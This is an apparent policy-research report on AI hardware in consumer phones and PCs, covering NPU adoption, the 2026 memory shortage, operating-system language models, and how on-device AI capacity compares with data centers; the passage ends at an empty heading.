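The growing share of AI PCs is weak evidence that people want AI on their PCs. Every Mac Apple sells has an NPU, and so do the main laptop processors from Intel, AMD and Qualcomm, so someone who wants a fast laptop with a good battery usually gets an NPU whether or not they care about it. Some cheaper machines are exceptions, such as those with AMD's Ryzen 7 8745HS, which is essentially the Ryzen 7 8845HS with its NPU disabled. Gartner's lower figures for desktops also suggest that buyers mostly take what the chip makers supply. Intel brought the NPU to its main desktop processors only in late 2024, about a year after laptops, and desktop users have no obvious reason to want AI so much less than laptop users.

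Many buyers were replacing PCs because of Windows rather than AI. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and many older PCs could not run Windows 11. Gartner (2025) reported in July that this replacement cycle remained a key driver of demand, although many organisations updated the PCs they already had. In August, Gartner forecast that users would buy AI PCs to prepare for the growing integration of AI, which suggests that they were paying for a future use.

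Some evidence does suggest that demand for local AI is growing. HP's executives said in November 2026 that customers who want to run AI locally were becoming a bigger source of growth as the Windows 11 replacements wound down (Alspach, 2026, *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*). IDC also sees growing interest in on-device AI because cloud computing is becoming more expensive, according to IT-Online's *PC shipments tank as memory crunch bites* (2026). But HP has an obvious interest in saying so, and neither account separates people who bought a PC for its AI functions from people who would have bought one anyway. Most buyers so far probably got an NPU because it came with the PC.

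The spread of NPUs therefore depends on the plans of a handful of chip designers. It would probably continue if the public lost interest in AI, at least until the designers decided that the chip area had a better use. A government that wanted to change what goes into PCs would also have to deal with only a few companies.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Every phone and PC needs DRAM for working memory and flash memory for storage. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the largest makers of DRAM, have shifted production from consumer memory to server modules and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits next to the processor in an AI accelerator. The research firm TrendForce estimated that data centers would take 70% of all memory chips made in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *2026 will bring sharpest PC declines in over a decade* (2026). A 32-gigabyte set of PC memory sold for $100 to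 $200 in October 2025, and by February 2026 prices started at about $350. Omdia's *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% in 3Q26 as Pull-Forward Demand Subsides* (2026) reports that memory and storage had risen from around 15% of the cost of a PC's parts to nearly 40% by October 2026.

IDC cut its forecasts for device sales as prices rose. In November 2025 it expected PC shipments to fall 2.4% in 2026. By March it expected them to fall 11.3%, although it also expected higher prices to raise the total value of the market by 1.6% (Ubrani and Reith, 2026: *IDC Cuts 2026 PC Outlook to -11.3%*). In February it expected phone shipments to fall 12.9%, and by August it expected a fall of 16.7% (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026: *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*).

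IDC has since replaced all of these figures. Its forecasts of December 2026, which IT之家's *IDC 预计：智能手机、个人电脑出货将连续 2 年出现双位数百分比下滑* (2026) summarises, are:

| | Shipments in 2026 | Shipments in 2027 | Average price in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs | 255 million (−13.9%) | 227 million (−11.2%) | $1,331 |
| Phones | 1.09 billion (−14.0%) | 953 million (−12.6%) | $682 |

Much of the decline in shipments has already happened. In the third quarter of 2026, PC shipments were 20.1% lower than a year earlier, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026), partly because shops and distributors were still selling stockpiled PCs. Phone shipments fell 22%, the largest yearly drop IDC has recorded for any quarter.

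The losses fall mostly on cheap devices, because memory makes up more of their cost and their makers have little profit to give up. The table combines Omdia's US figures for PCs with IDC's worldwide figures for phones. The company figures come from IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026).

| Devices | Period | Change in shipments |
|---|---|---|
| US PCs under $699 | Second quarter of 2026, on a year earlier | −6.5% |
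| US PCs over $1,500 | Second quarter of 2026, on a year earlier | +36.8% |
| Phones from Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo | Third quarter of 2026, on a year earlier | −29% to −35% |
| Phones from Apple and Samsung | Third quarter of 2026, on a year earlier | −4% to −6% |
| Phones under $200 | Forecast, 2025 to 2027 | 533 million to 180 million (−66%) |
| All other phones | Forecast, 2025 to 2027 | 734 million to 773 million (+5%) |

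The last row is IDC's total minus its figure for phones under $200. It suggests that the whole decline is in cheap phones, but this is partly an effect of the $200 cutoff. A phone that sold for $180 in 2025 may sell for $230 in 2027, which would move it into the more expensive group with the same chip. The number of phones with good NPUs may therefore not grow by as much as 5%, though it is unlikely to fall as sharply as the number of cheap phones.

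AI PC shipments have probably kept growing. If AI PCs made up 31% of shipments in 2025 and total shipments fell 13.9% in 2026, AI PC shipments still rose as long as their share passed 36% (31 ÷ 0.861). Omdia's US figure is well above that, and so is HP's, at nearly 60% in its latest quarter. HP shipped 29% fewer PCs that quarter than a year before, but its AI PC shipments still equaled about 43% of all the PCs it shipped in the earlier quarter. Counterpoint expects the memory shortage to push the market toward expensive AI PCs, because buyers are more willing to pay higher prices for better performance and on-device AI, according to EMSNow's *Memory Crunch Ends PC Recovery as Global Shipments Decline for First Time*.

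The shortage may do more to limit what these machines can run. HP responded by promoting configurations with less memory, and Ubrani and Reith expected other manufacturers to consider lower specifications. A laptop with a 50-TOPS NPU and 8 gigabytes of memory counts as an AI PC in most statistics, but it falls short of Microsoft's 16-gigabyte minimum for a Copilot+ PC and has little room for a language model.

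Cheap devices can have NPUs too. Apple's low-cost MacBook Neo has one, like every other Mac with an Apple chip, and IDC's *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026) credits competition from the Neo with keeping some inexpensive laptops on sale. But Gartner expects PCs under $500 to disappear by 2028. Many people who would have bought one will keep an old PC, which usually has no NPU.

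The shortage is the clearest case so far of demand for AI and general-purpose computing merging. It also suggests that a limit on AI might not help other buyers quickly. IDC notes that long-term supply agreements already run to 2030 or 2031 and that manufacturers give AI customers priority. Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that, according to IDC's analysts, PC sales would not rebound even if demand for AI cooled. A legal limit on AI data centers might have a faster effect than a market slowdown, since buyers who could not use the memory would try to cancel their contracts or resell it. But high-bandwidth memory doesn't fit into a phone or laptop, and factories would need time to switch back.

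### When most PCs in use will have an NPU

The number of PCs in use with an NPU depends on how many new ones people buy and how long they keep old ones. Imagine a fleet of 500 PCs whose owners replace the oldest 100 each year, so that each PC lasts five years. Assume that no PC sold before 2024 had an NPU, and use Gartner's shares of August 2025 for 2024 to 2026. For later years, assume 70% in 2027, 85% in 2028 and 95% from 2029, in line with Gartner's view that AI PCs will be the norm by then. At the end of 2028, the fleet consists of the PCs bought in the previous five years, and the number with an NPU is:

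15.6 + 31.0 + 54.7 + 70 + 85 = 256.3 out of 500, or **51%**

The memory shortage delays this. If purchases follow IDC's forecasts for shipments, they fall from 100 in 2025 to 86.1 in 2026 and 76.5 in 2027. Suppose they stay there, the fleet remains at 500, and owners still retire the oldest PCs first. With the same shares as before, the count at the end of 2028 is:

15.6 + 31.0 + 47.1 + 53.5 + 65.0 = 212.2 out of 500, or **42%**

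The share of PCs with neural accelerators now passes 50% in 2029. By the end of that year, the oldest PCs in the fleet are almost six years old, so the typical lifetime has grown by about 17%. This is close to Gartner's forecast that business buyers will keep PCs 15% longer and consumers 20% longer.

A third version combines the lower purchases with Gartner's later prediction that AI PCs will not reach half of the market until 2028. It assumes that their share is 37% in 2026, 43% in 2027, 50% in 2028, 65% in 2029 and 80% in 2030.

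| End of year | Steady purchases, original shares | Shortage, original shares | Shortage, slower shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | 19% | 16% |
| 2027 | 34% | 29% | 22% |
| 2028 | 51% | 42% | 30% |
| 2029 | 67% | 56% | 39% |
| 2030 | 80% | 69% | 49% |

The middle column is the most plausible, because it includes the fall in shipments and because the shares Omdia and HP report for 2026 are well above 37%. It puts the halfway point in 2029. That date depends more on how long PCs last than on the starting conditions. Counting the Macs that had NPUs before 2024 would add three or four percentage points in 2026 but very little by 2028. If PCs lasted seven years instead of five, the share would not reach half until the end of 2029, even with steady purchases.

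Because people replace PCs slowly, a rule that defined AI hardware as anything with an NPU would cover only about a fifth of today's PCs, but well over half by 2030. If new consumer NPUs were banned from the end of 2027, 22% to 34% of PCs in use would already have one, and the newest of those would stay in use until about 2033.

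## Do ordinary phones and PCs depend on their AI hardware?

Most of what people do with a phone or PC doesn't depend on its AI hardware. About four in five PCs in use have no NPU, and they run the same browsers, spreadsheets and games as PCs with one. Phones rely on the NPU more, mainly for the camera and face unlock. The newer language-model features are less clear-cut, because Apple, Google and Microsoft now supply them as parts of the operating system, and Apple no longer offers a switch that turns all of them off. These features are hard to remove, but so far the rest of the system works without them.

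### Language models inside the operating system

A language model takes up gigabytes of storage, so a phone would soon fill up if every app included its own. Each of the three companies therefore provides one model that apps share. An app sends text to the model and gets text back through a programming interface (API), a set of commands that the system accepts from apps.

| | iPhone, iPad and Mac | Android | Windows |
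|---|---|---|---|
| Shared language model | AFM 3 Core or AFM 3 Core Advanced | Gemini Nano | Phi Silica |
| Weights | 3 billion, or 20 billion with 1–4 billion in use | effectively about 2 or 4 billion in the newest version | 3.3 billion at its 2024 launch |
| Where it runs | iPhone 15 Pro, iPhone 16 and later; Macs with an M1 or later | mostly recent, expensive phones | Copilot+ PCs; in preview, other PCs with a suitable GPU |
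| How apps call it | Foundation Models framework | ML Kit GenAI APIs | Windows AI APIs |
| What sends harder requests to a data center | the operating system, for Apple's own features | usually the app | usually the app |

The larger of Apple's two models has too many weights for a phone's working memory. As Apple explains, the phone keeps them in flash storage, which has more room but is slower. Fetching different weights from flash for every token would take too long, so the phone chooses them once per request:

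1. A small part of the model reads the request and selects the groups of weights, or "experts", that suit it.
2. The phone copies those experts from flash into memory, next to a set of weights that every request uses.
3. The phone writes the answer with this smaller model and selects new experts from time to time.

Apple compressed its 2025 on-device model to about 2 bits per weight. If it did the same here, the full model takes up about 5 gigabytes of flash storage, but the 1 to 4 billion weights in use need only 0.25 to 1 gigabyte of memory. Apple says the full set of AI features takes up to 14 gigabytes of storage on its most capable devices and up to 8 on the others. Christoffel reported in *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models* (2026) that iOS 27, released in September 2026, almost doubled the requirement on the newest iPhones.

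On Android, Gemini Nano runs in AICore, a system service that also keeps the model up to date, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*. Google (2026) said in April that the model was available on over 140 million devices, less than 5% of the 3 billion active Android devices it reported in 2021. Far fewer phones can run the newest version, Nano 4. Google's list included seven in August, according to Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026).

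Windows installs the Phi Silica model on Copilot+ PCs and updates it separately from the rest of the system. Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components* describes the model as part of Windows, and the company wants features that use it to feel "built-in rather than bolted on".

Apple's system automatically determines whether the device can handle a request. If not, it can use a larger model on Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that, according to Apple, do not keep the user's data. The most demanding requests go to Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centers. An organization cannot set a general rule that limits AI to the device. Apple told a developer that administrators could only turn off the individual features that might use a server.

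On Android and Windows, the app's developer usually chooses whether AI runs on the device or in the cloud. Gemini Nano and Phi Silica run only on the device, so an app that needs a stronger model must call a cloud service separately. A Google speaker at a 2026 conference run by AI Engineer said translation and other tasks that need little context were good candidates for running on the phone. One app can use both the device and the cloud, and users often cannot tell which produced an answer.

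### A message summary from tap to answer

An Android chat app can use a ready-made function to summarize a long group chat. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* describes the function as turning articles or conversations into a bulleted list.

1. The app asks the system whether this phone supports summaries. If it doesn't, the app has to hide the button or send the text to a server.
2. If the phone supports summaries but the model is missing, the system downloads it.
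3. The app passes the conversation to the API, which hands it to AICore.
4. Gemini Nano reads the whole conversation and then writes the summary one token at a time.
5. The app shows the list. The conversation has not left the phone.

An iPhone automatically adds summaries to the list of conversations in Messages, unless the user turns them off in the app's settings.

The NPU is useful for some of this work, but none of it strictly requires one. Take a conversation of 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) and a summary of 100 tokens, and apply the speeds that Cai and colleagues measured on the Xiaomi 15 with a model of 1.5 billion weights:

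| Processor | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPU alone | 0.8 s | 4.8 s | 5.6 s |
| CPU alone | 3.0 s | 1.9 s | 4.9 s |
| GPU alone | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 3.5 s |
| NPU reads, CPU writes | 0.8 s | 1.9 s | **2.7 s** |

With the NPU switched off, this phone would take 3.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These figures leave out energy use, which is the NPU's main advantage, and the time to load the model and pass work between processors. A larger model would be slower on every processor. Phi Silica divided the work the same way when Microsoft introduced it in 2024. According to Maginative's *Microsoft Unveils Phi Silica*, the NPU read the prompt at 650 tokens a second while using 1.5 watts, and the CPU wrote the answer at about 27 tokens a second.

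### What stops working without the AI hardware

A function can lose its AI support if the user switches the feature off, the NPU is missing or disabled, or the data center can't be reached.

| Function | User switches it off | No working NPU | No AI data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face unlock on a recent iPhone | Passcode still works | Fails unless Apple rewrites the software | No change |
| Photo processing | Plainer photos | Slower, with more battery use, or plainer photos | No change |
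| Dictation | User types | Slower on the CPU, or a server does it | No change where speech recognition runs on the device |
| Summaries and rewriting | User reads and writes unaided | Runs on the CPU or GPU if the maker allows it, otherwise fails | No change where the model is on the device |
| Image generation on an iPhone | Unavailable | No change to the server's part | Fails |
| Calls, files, spreadsheets, web pages | Not applicable | No change | No change |

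Face unlock on an iPhone is the clearest case of dependence. The phone uses neural networks to compare the face it sees with a stored record, and since the A14 chip of 2020 it has run them on the NPU in a protected mode, so disabling the NPU would disable face unlock. This dependence results from Apple's design, since Microsoft introduced face unlock for Windows in 2015, years before any Windows laptop had an NPU. Every iPhone also accepts a passcode.

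Google's Pixel 2 phone, released in 2017, provided something close to an accidental test of taking photos with the accelerator switched off. Google sold the phone with its separate image-processing chip, the Pixel Visual Core, inactive. The phone's own camera app still combined several exposures into one picture, a technique Google calls HDR+, on the ordinary processor. Google said the chip could do the same work five times as fast on less than a tenth of the energy. HDR+ consisted mostly of conventional arithmetic, and later phones have added neural networks that need more computation, so the loss would probably be larger today. A phone without its accelerator would still take photos, but it might drop the most demanding effects or need several seconds to finish a picture.

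iPhones originally sent dictation to Apple's servers, but from 2021 those with an A12 chip or newer could process it on the device. Microsoft says it is now testing speech recognition that runs on a PC's CPU and so doesn't need an NPU.

An older function can become a language-model feature, as dictation has on some Apple devices. On those that support the 20-billion-weight model, it now handles dictation. In Apple's own tests, people preferred the new system's output in 44.7% of comparisons and the previous system's in 17.6%. Apple (2026) limits the improvement to products with the advanced model, which implies that other devices still use older software. If Apple stopped maintaining that software, dictation would depend on a large model even though it worked for years without one.

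Whether a device can use AI to summarize and rewrite text depends as much on the software maker's decisions as on the hardware. Apps could use Phi Silica only on a Copilot+ PC until Microsoft released a preview that runs it on GPUs. The model could run without an NPU once Microsoft had adapted the software. Windows ML, Microsoft's system for developers who bring their own models, works with NPUs, GPUs and CPUs. Apple offers no such choice of processor for its own model on older iPhones, probably because they have too little memory.

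An ordinary outage is a small-scale version of losing a data center. Apple says that when Private Cloud Compute is unavailable, features that run on the device continue to work and the others show an alert. Even without an outage, users have to do without Siri AI, image creation and some photo editing once they reach Apple's daily limits, which exist because these features rely on server models. Apple plans to charge for additional use.

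Functions without neural networks are the largest group and the easiest to overlook. An iPhone does not need a language model to set an alarm, open a spreadsheet or encrypt a file. An app can add AI to such a task, such as a chatbot in a spreadsheet, but the formulas would still calculate without it.

### Why the features are hard to switch off

Apple's AI features have become harder to turn off all at once. Before iOS 27, a single switch turned off Apple Intelligence and deleted its models from the device, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence*. iOS 27 has no such switch. According to Engadget's *How to disable or restrict your iPhone's Apple Intelligence features*, there are separate settings for summaries of messages, email and notifications, and the controls for writing help and image creation are under Screen Time, the parental controls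 menu. Users can also go back to the older Siri. Dormann (2026), a security analyst, reported that the upgrade switched Apple Intelligence features back on for people who had turned them off.

Switching features off individually doesn't normally free the storage that Apple Intelligence uses. But Apple Intelligence works only if Siri and the device use the same supported language, and people have used this requirement to free space. Business Today's *Apple Intelligence is eating 15GB on your iPhone* reports that GSMArena set Siri to South African English and restarted the phone, which reduced the storage for Apple Intelligence to about 100 megabytes. The phone lost some AI features but still worked as a phone. Apple doesn't support this method and could end it with an update.

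Windows has no single switch either, but it does have a setting that controls which apps may use the models on the PC. When the website Notebookcheck tested the Home edition, the apps with access by default included Notepad, Paint, Photos and Outlook, according to Centrum.cz's *Windows 11 můžete zbavit AI*. Turning this setting off leaves cloud features running, including some of Notepad's writing tools. Users can uninstall Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, like any other app, but Windows Latest's *How I disabled 13 AI features in Windows 11 safely* (2026) reports that removing the Copilot logo from the search box required editing the system's registry.

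Companies have more control over Windows' AI features than home users. The technology site Neowin compiled a list of ten policies for managing these features, which Mynavi News' *Windows 11のAI機能を無効化できない？* (2026) reproduces. The Enterprise and Education editions support all ten, Pro supports six, and Home supports none. Home users can still change ordinary settings. For example, Recall takes regular snapshots of the screen so that users can search their past activity. It saves nothing until the user agrees, and users can remove it completely.

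After users objected to Recall, Microsoft also dropped its plan to put Copilot suggestions into notifications, according to Kundu's *Microsoft is backing away from putting Copilot everywhere in Windows 11*. ITC.ua's *Microsoft передумала інтегрувати Copilot у сповіщення та "Налаштування" в Windows 11* reports that unnamed sources told Windows Central the remaining AI features would be optional. Microsoft has since continued to add AI to Windows under other names, including an assistant in the Settings app.

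### Required layer or optional addition

People who see AI as a required layer of the operating system can point to Apple's missing switch and to the apps that call the shared models. HotHardware's *Apple Releases iOS 27 And macOS 27 Golden Gate* goes as far as advising people who dislike AI to stay on the previous versions. But a feature that users can't delete isn't necessarily one that the system needs. A better test is whether the same operating system runs where the AI features are absent, and there are many places where it does:

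- iOS 27 works on the iPhone 11 and later, but Apple Intelligence needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro, according to Business Today's *iOS 27, iPadOS 27 rolls out*.
- Apple Intelligence doesn't work on iPhones bought in mainland China, and Microsoft doesn't offer Phi Silica there.
- iPhones and iPads in the European Union launched iOS 27 without the new Siri, as Thurrott's *Apple Reveals New Siri AI and Other Software Updates* reported in advance.
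- A Mac that starts from an external drive runs macOS with Apple Intelligence disabled, according to mjtsai (2026), in *Apple Intelligence in appleOS 27*.

These cases show that Apple's systems can work without language models, but not that they can work without an NPU, since even the iPhone 11 has one, as does every Mac that can run macOS 27. The evidence on that point comes from the many Windows PCs without an NPU.

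Dependence could still grow app by app. Android Authority reports that two Android features increasingly need newer hardware, a dictation feature in Google's keyboard (Rambler) and a tool that builds home-screen widgets from a description. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* announces free access to its on-device model for developers, and free use of a server model for small developers. Developers who can count on a model being present have less reason to write a version of their app that works without it. For now, leaving out that version is risky for most apps, since most Android phones and PCs can't run the shared model. The strongest sign of a change would be a new version of Windows or iOS that couldn't be installed on devices without one.

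### How much people use the AI hardware

There is little public evidence of how much people use the AI hardware in their devices. Google's figure of 140 million devices includes those whose owners have never opened a feature that calls Gemini Nano. Windows records which apps have used its on-device models, and its Task Manager shows how busy the NPU is, but Microsoft doesn't publish average usage. Even good measurements of NPU activity would be hard to interpret, because the features that use the NPU longest aren't necessarily the ones people value most. Blurring the background in an hour-long video call keeps an NPU busy for an hour, and unlocking a phone by face takes only a moment, but many owners would miss face unlock more.

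The evidence on why people buy is somewhat better. In a 2025 survey by the technology site CNET, only 11% of American smartphone owners gave AI features as a reason to upgrade. In January 2026 Dell's head of product, Kevin Terwilliger, said that consumers were not buying PCs for AI and that AI probably confused them, although all the PCs Dell was announcing had an NPU. His statement carries some weight because Dell would gain from saying the opposite. HP's claim in November that customers wanted local AI could also be right, since it concerned a later period and HP has many business buyers. Neither the survey nor the companies measured how people use a device after buying it, and many owners use AI every day in their camera without thinking of it as AI.

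### What restraint on frontier AI would leave alone

Proposals to slow frontier AI concern the most capable models, which companies train on many thousands of data-center accelerators at once. The neural networks that unlock a device by face or brighten a dark photo do nothing to advance those models. Sastry and colleagues' recommendation to exempt small-scale AI computing would cover both uses. A rule would affect them only if it defined AI so broadly that any neural network or any NPU counted.

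A limit on training could still affect phones indirectly. Apple developed its models with Google and trained them, including the ones that run on the device, on Google's TPUs. If a limit stopped that training, the models already on phones would keep working, because each phone holds its own copy of the weights, but improvements would slow or stop. The on-device models are small, however, so a limit only on very large training runs could still allow updates to them.

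## How much AI work can phones and PCs do?

Phones and PCs can already answer many everyday questions with small language models, although more slowly than a data center. They do badly on long, multi-step AI tasks, and they cannot train a frontier model. Adding up the advertised speeds of all their NPUs makes them seem more capable, because there are so many of these devices.

### Combined capacity on paper

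Gartner forecast shipments of 77.8 million AI PCs for 2025. If each had a 40-TOPS NPU, with a TPP of 320, their combined capacity would be:

77.8 million × 320 ÷ 15,840 = **1.6 million H100-equivalents**

OpenAI used about as much computing power for all its research, training and products at the end of 2025. It had roughly 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The world's data centers had far more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold AI chips worth about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The total sold was probably near 31 million by mid-2026, because Epoch AI's figures imply about 12 million in mid-2025, and Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold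 over the following year.

The PC figure covers only one year's machines, so it is fairer to compare it with one year's data-center chips. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of those chips tripled in 2025, which means about 13 million H100-equivalents were new. AI PCs added about 12% as much computing capacity. That percentage is probably falling. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity are growing about 2.5-fold a year. Before the memory shortage, Gartner forecast that AI PC shipments in 2026 would be 1.8 times the 2025 figure. For AI PCs to keep pace, the average NPU would also have to become over a third faster.

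Phones have a larger combined capacity. Manufacturers shipped about 1.27 billion in 2025, based on IDC's figures, and 25% to 60% of new phones can probably run a small language model. The low estimate below uses the smaller share and the 16 TOPS that Cai and colleagues measured on a Xiaomi 15. The high estimate uses the larger share and the 35 TOPS that Apple advertises for its A17 Pro.

| Hardware from 2025 | Assumption | H100-equivalents |
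|---|---|---|
| AI PCs | 77.8 million at 40 TOPS | 1.6 million |
| Phones, low estimate | 317 million at 16 TOPS | 2.6 million |
| Phones, high estimate | 760 million at 35 TOPS | 13.4 million |
| New data-center AI chips | Stock tripled to 20 million | about 13 million |

On paper, then, one year's phones might match one year's data-center chips, but all of these numbers are rough. The PC estimate is too high for laptops with older NPUs of about 11 TOPS, but it leaves out every GPU. Counting all the processors on Intel's Lunar Lake would triple that chip's contribution, and a gaming PC with a large graphics card would add much more. For data centers, most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a margin of error of about 1.5 times in either direction, and they cover only the five largest designers of AI chips.

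### Why the total misleads

The total is a theoretical peak. When a language model writes, the limit is usually memory bandwidth, as it was on the Xiaomi phone, and only the active weights (the ones the model uses for the current token) count:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights

A model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes. For one user at a time, the limits are:

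- Laptop with 120 GB/s of memory bandwidth: 120 ÷ 4 = **30 tokens a second**
- H100 with 3,350 GB/s: 3,350 ÷ 4 = about **840 tokens a second**

The H100 has 50 times the laptop's arithmetic speed but generates text only 28 times as fast, so 50 laptops with one user each could together generate more text than one H100 with a single user.

But a data center shares each H100 among many users. A token from this model takes about 16 billion operations, two for each weight. Generating 840 tokens a second for one user therefore uses less than 1% of the H100's arithmetic capacity, and generating 30 a second uses just over 1% of the laptop's. The data center can use the rest by batching, which means reading each weight once and applying it to many users' requests. A laptop normally handles one request from one user at a time, so most of its rated capacity stays idle.

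*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of batching on Nvidia's B200, a newer data-center GPU, using a model with 8 billion weights. With one query at a time, the chip drew 255 watts and used 6,449 joules per query. With 64 at a time, it drew 883 watts but used 548 joules per query. Those figures imply that it answered about 40 times as many queries per second when handling 64 at a time.

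Cloud prices reflect this efficiency. In August 2025, text from the same model cost 13.8 cents per million tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A laptop writing 30 tokens a second for 24 hours would produce 2.6 million tokens, worth about 36 cents at that price.

Peak operations are a poor guide even for comparing data-center chips. Epoch AI's index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By this index, Nvidia's GB300 has 8 times the capacity of the older H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), although its advantage in peak 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. Li found that the world's capacity on this index grew 4.6-fold in the year when peak operations grew 2.6-fold. The index is a calculation, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the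 predicted speed. Still, the gap between data centers and personal devices such as phones and PCs is probably widening faster than a count of H100-equivalents suggests.

### Everyday questions

A small model can be useful to one person if it answers that person's questions well enough and without a long wait, even if it can't match a data center's output. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, released the largest test of this in November 2025.

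- **Models:** more than 20 "local" models with at most 20 billion active weights, mainly from the Qwen3, GPT-OSS, Gemma 3 and Granite 4.0 families.
- **Hardware:** eight accelerators, including Apple's M4 Max in a desktop Mac and the B200, with a separate test on an iPhone 16 Pro.
- **Queries:** 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts from a collection called WildChat, 500,000 reasoning questions, mostly about science and mathematics, and 38,500 multiple-choice questions from two exam-style benchmarks.
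- **Scoring:** for the chats, another AI model compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and a win or tie counted as success. The other questions had reference answers.

The headline result was that local models could answer 88.7% of the queries. This counts a query as answered if any of the 20-odd models got it right, so a user would need all of those models and a perfect way to choose among them. Single models did worse:

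| What answered the query | Share answered |
|---|---|
| The best of more than 20 local models, chosen for each query | 88.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model in 2025 | 80.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the best single local model | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.6% |

Choosing the best of many attempts raises the score even if the models guess at random. On a question with ten possible answers, 20 random guesses would include at least one correct answer 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge this selection effect, which let the local models as a group beat three frontier models as a group on some benchmarks. The two multiple-choice sets also count for half of the single-model averages, although they contain under 4% of the questions. The share of reasoning questions that at least one local model solved is 88.3% in the paper's main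 text but 63.0% in its appendix.

The 71.3% for a single model is therefore the more useful number, but reaching it takes a computer with an unusual amount of memory. The model, GPT-OSS-120B, has about 120 billion weights. It uses only a few billion of them for each token, which keeps it fast, but the computer has to hold them all in memory, and at 4 bits each they fill about 60 gigabytes. The Mac in the study had 128 gigabytes. A typical new laptop with 16 gigabytes could run a smaller model such as Qwen3-8B, which answered 57.5%.

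Phones did even worse. On a subset of the queries, an iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen3-4B at 4 bits answered 38.0% correctly and took an average of 37 seconds for each. The Mac ran the same model in 3.5 seconds and answered 44.5% correctly. The phone used less energy, about 350 joules per query compared with the Mac's 840. Each query therefore uses little of the phone's battery, but most people would not wait 37 seconds for an answer that is more likely to be wrong than right.

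Results also varied with the kind of question. The best single local model matched or beat the reference answer on 88.9% of the chats but got 64.9% of the reasoning questions right. Many chats are requests for writing or general advice, which a small model can handle well. The researchers selected the hardest reasoning questions because even the larger models could not solve them, and about 95% of those remained unsolved.

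Local models have improved quickly. The best model and hardware of 2023 answered 23.2% of the queries, compared with 48.7% for those of 2024 and 71.3% for those of 2025. Some of that gain came from more memory, since the 2023 test used a workstation graphics card with only 24 gigabytes.

The study's title refers to the share of queries a model answers divided by the power the chip draws. On this measure, the data-center chips scored at least 1.4 times as high as the M4 Max when running the same models. But the measure doesn't account for how long an answer takes, and this comparison gave each chip one query at a time. When the share is divided by energy instead of power, the B200 scored 1.6 to 2.3 times as high as the M4 Max. Processing queries in batches of 64 would raise the B200's lead to about 28 times for Qwen3-8B.

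Saad-Falcon and colleagues nevertheless argue that local devices could save energy overall. They simulated a day with 80.2 million queries, in which a program sent easy ones to small models on Macs and hard ones to Qwen3-235B in a data center. When the program chose correctly 80% of the time, energy use was 64% lower than if every query had gone to the large model. The researchers point out that the saving came mainly from using smaller models. A data center could run those models too, and it would probably save more energy than the Macs did because it can batch queries.

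The better reasons to run AI locally are privacy, offline use, and no usage charges. A shortage of data-center capacity could become another. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarizes an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold. If that continues, AI companies will have good reason to move simple requests onto their customers' devices.

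For short questions, drafts and summaries, a PC with plenty of memory can already do most of what people ask of a chatbot. An ordinary laptop can do perhaps half to two thirds of it, and a phone less. These figures cover only English chats with one message and one reply, and they leave out long documents, images and tasks in which the model has to use other software.

### Models that fit on one gaming GPU

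Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer GPU trailed frontier models in data centers by a year or less. Epoch AI compared them using two sets of exam-style questions, an index that combines several benchmarks, and a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A copy of the original finding on Longterm Wiki gives a gap of 6 to 12 months for models that fit on an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming GPU, which then cost under $2,500.

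According to the same text, the gap in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks. The results of Saad-Falcon and colleagues fit this, since their local models came much closer to the frontier on some sets of questions than on others.

A gaming GPU is also much better at this work than the chip in a typical AI PC. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory and reads it at about 1,790 gigabytes a second. The largest models in Epoch AI's comparison had about 40 billion weights, or 20 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the card could write up to about 90 tokens a second. The laptop from the earlier example would write 6, if it had enough memory to hold the model. Most people would therefore wait longer than a year for a frontier ability to reach their own computer, unless smaller models improve faster than frontier models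 do.

According to Epoch AI's 2026 update, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The average gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index is about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The comparison includes open models of any size, and many are far too big for a gaming GPU. Those that do fit must therefore trail by at least four months on the same index, and probably by more.

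### Long agent tasks

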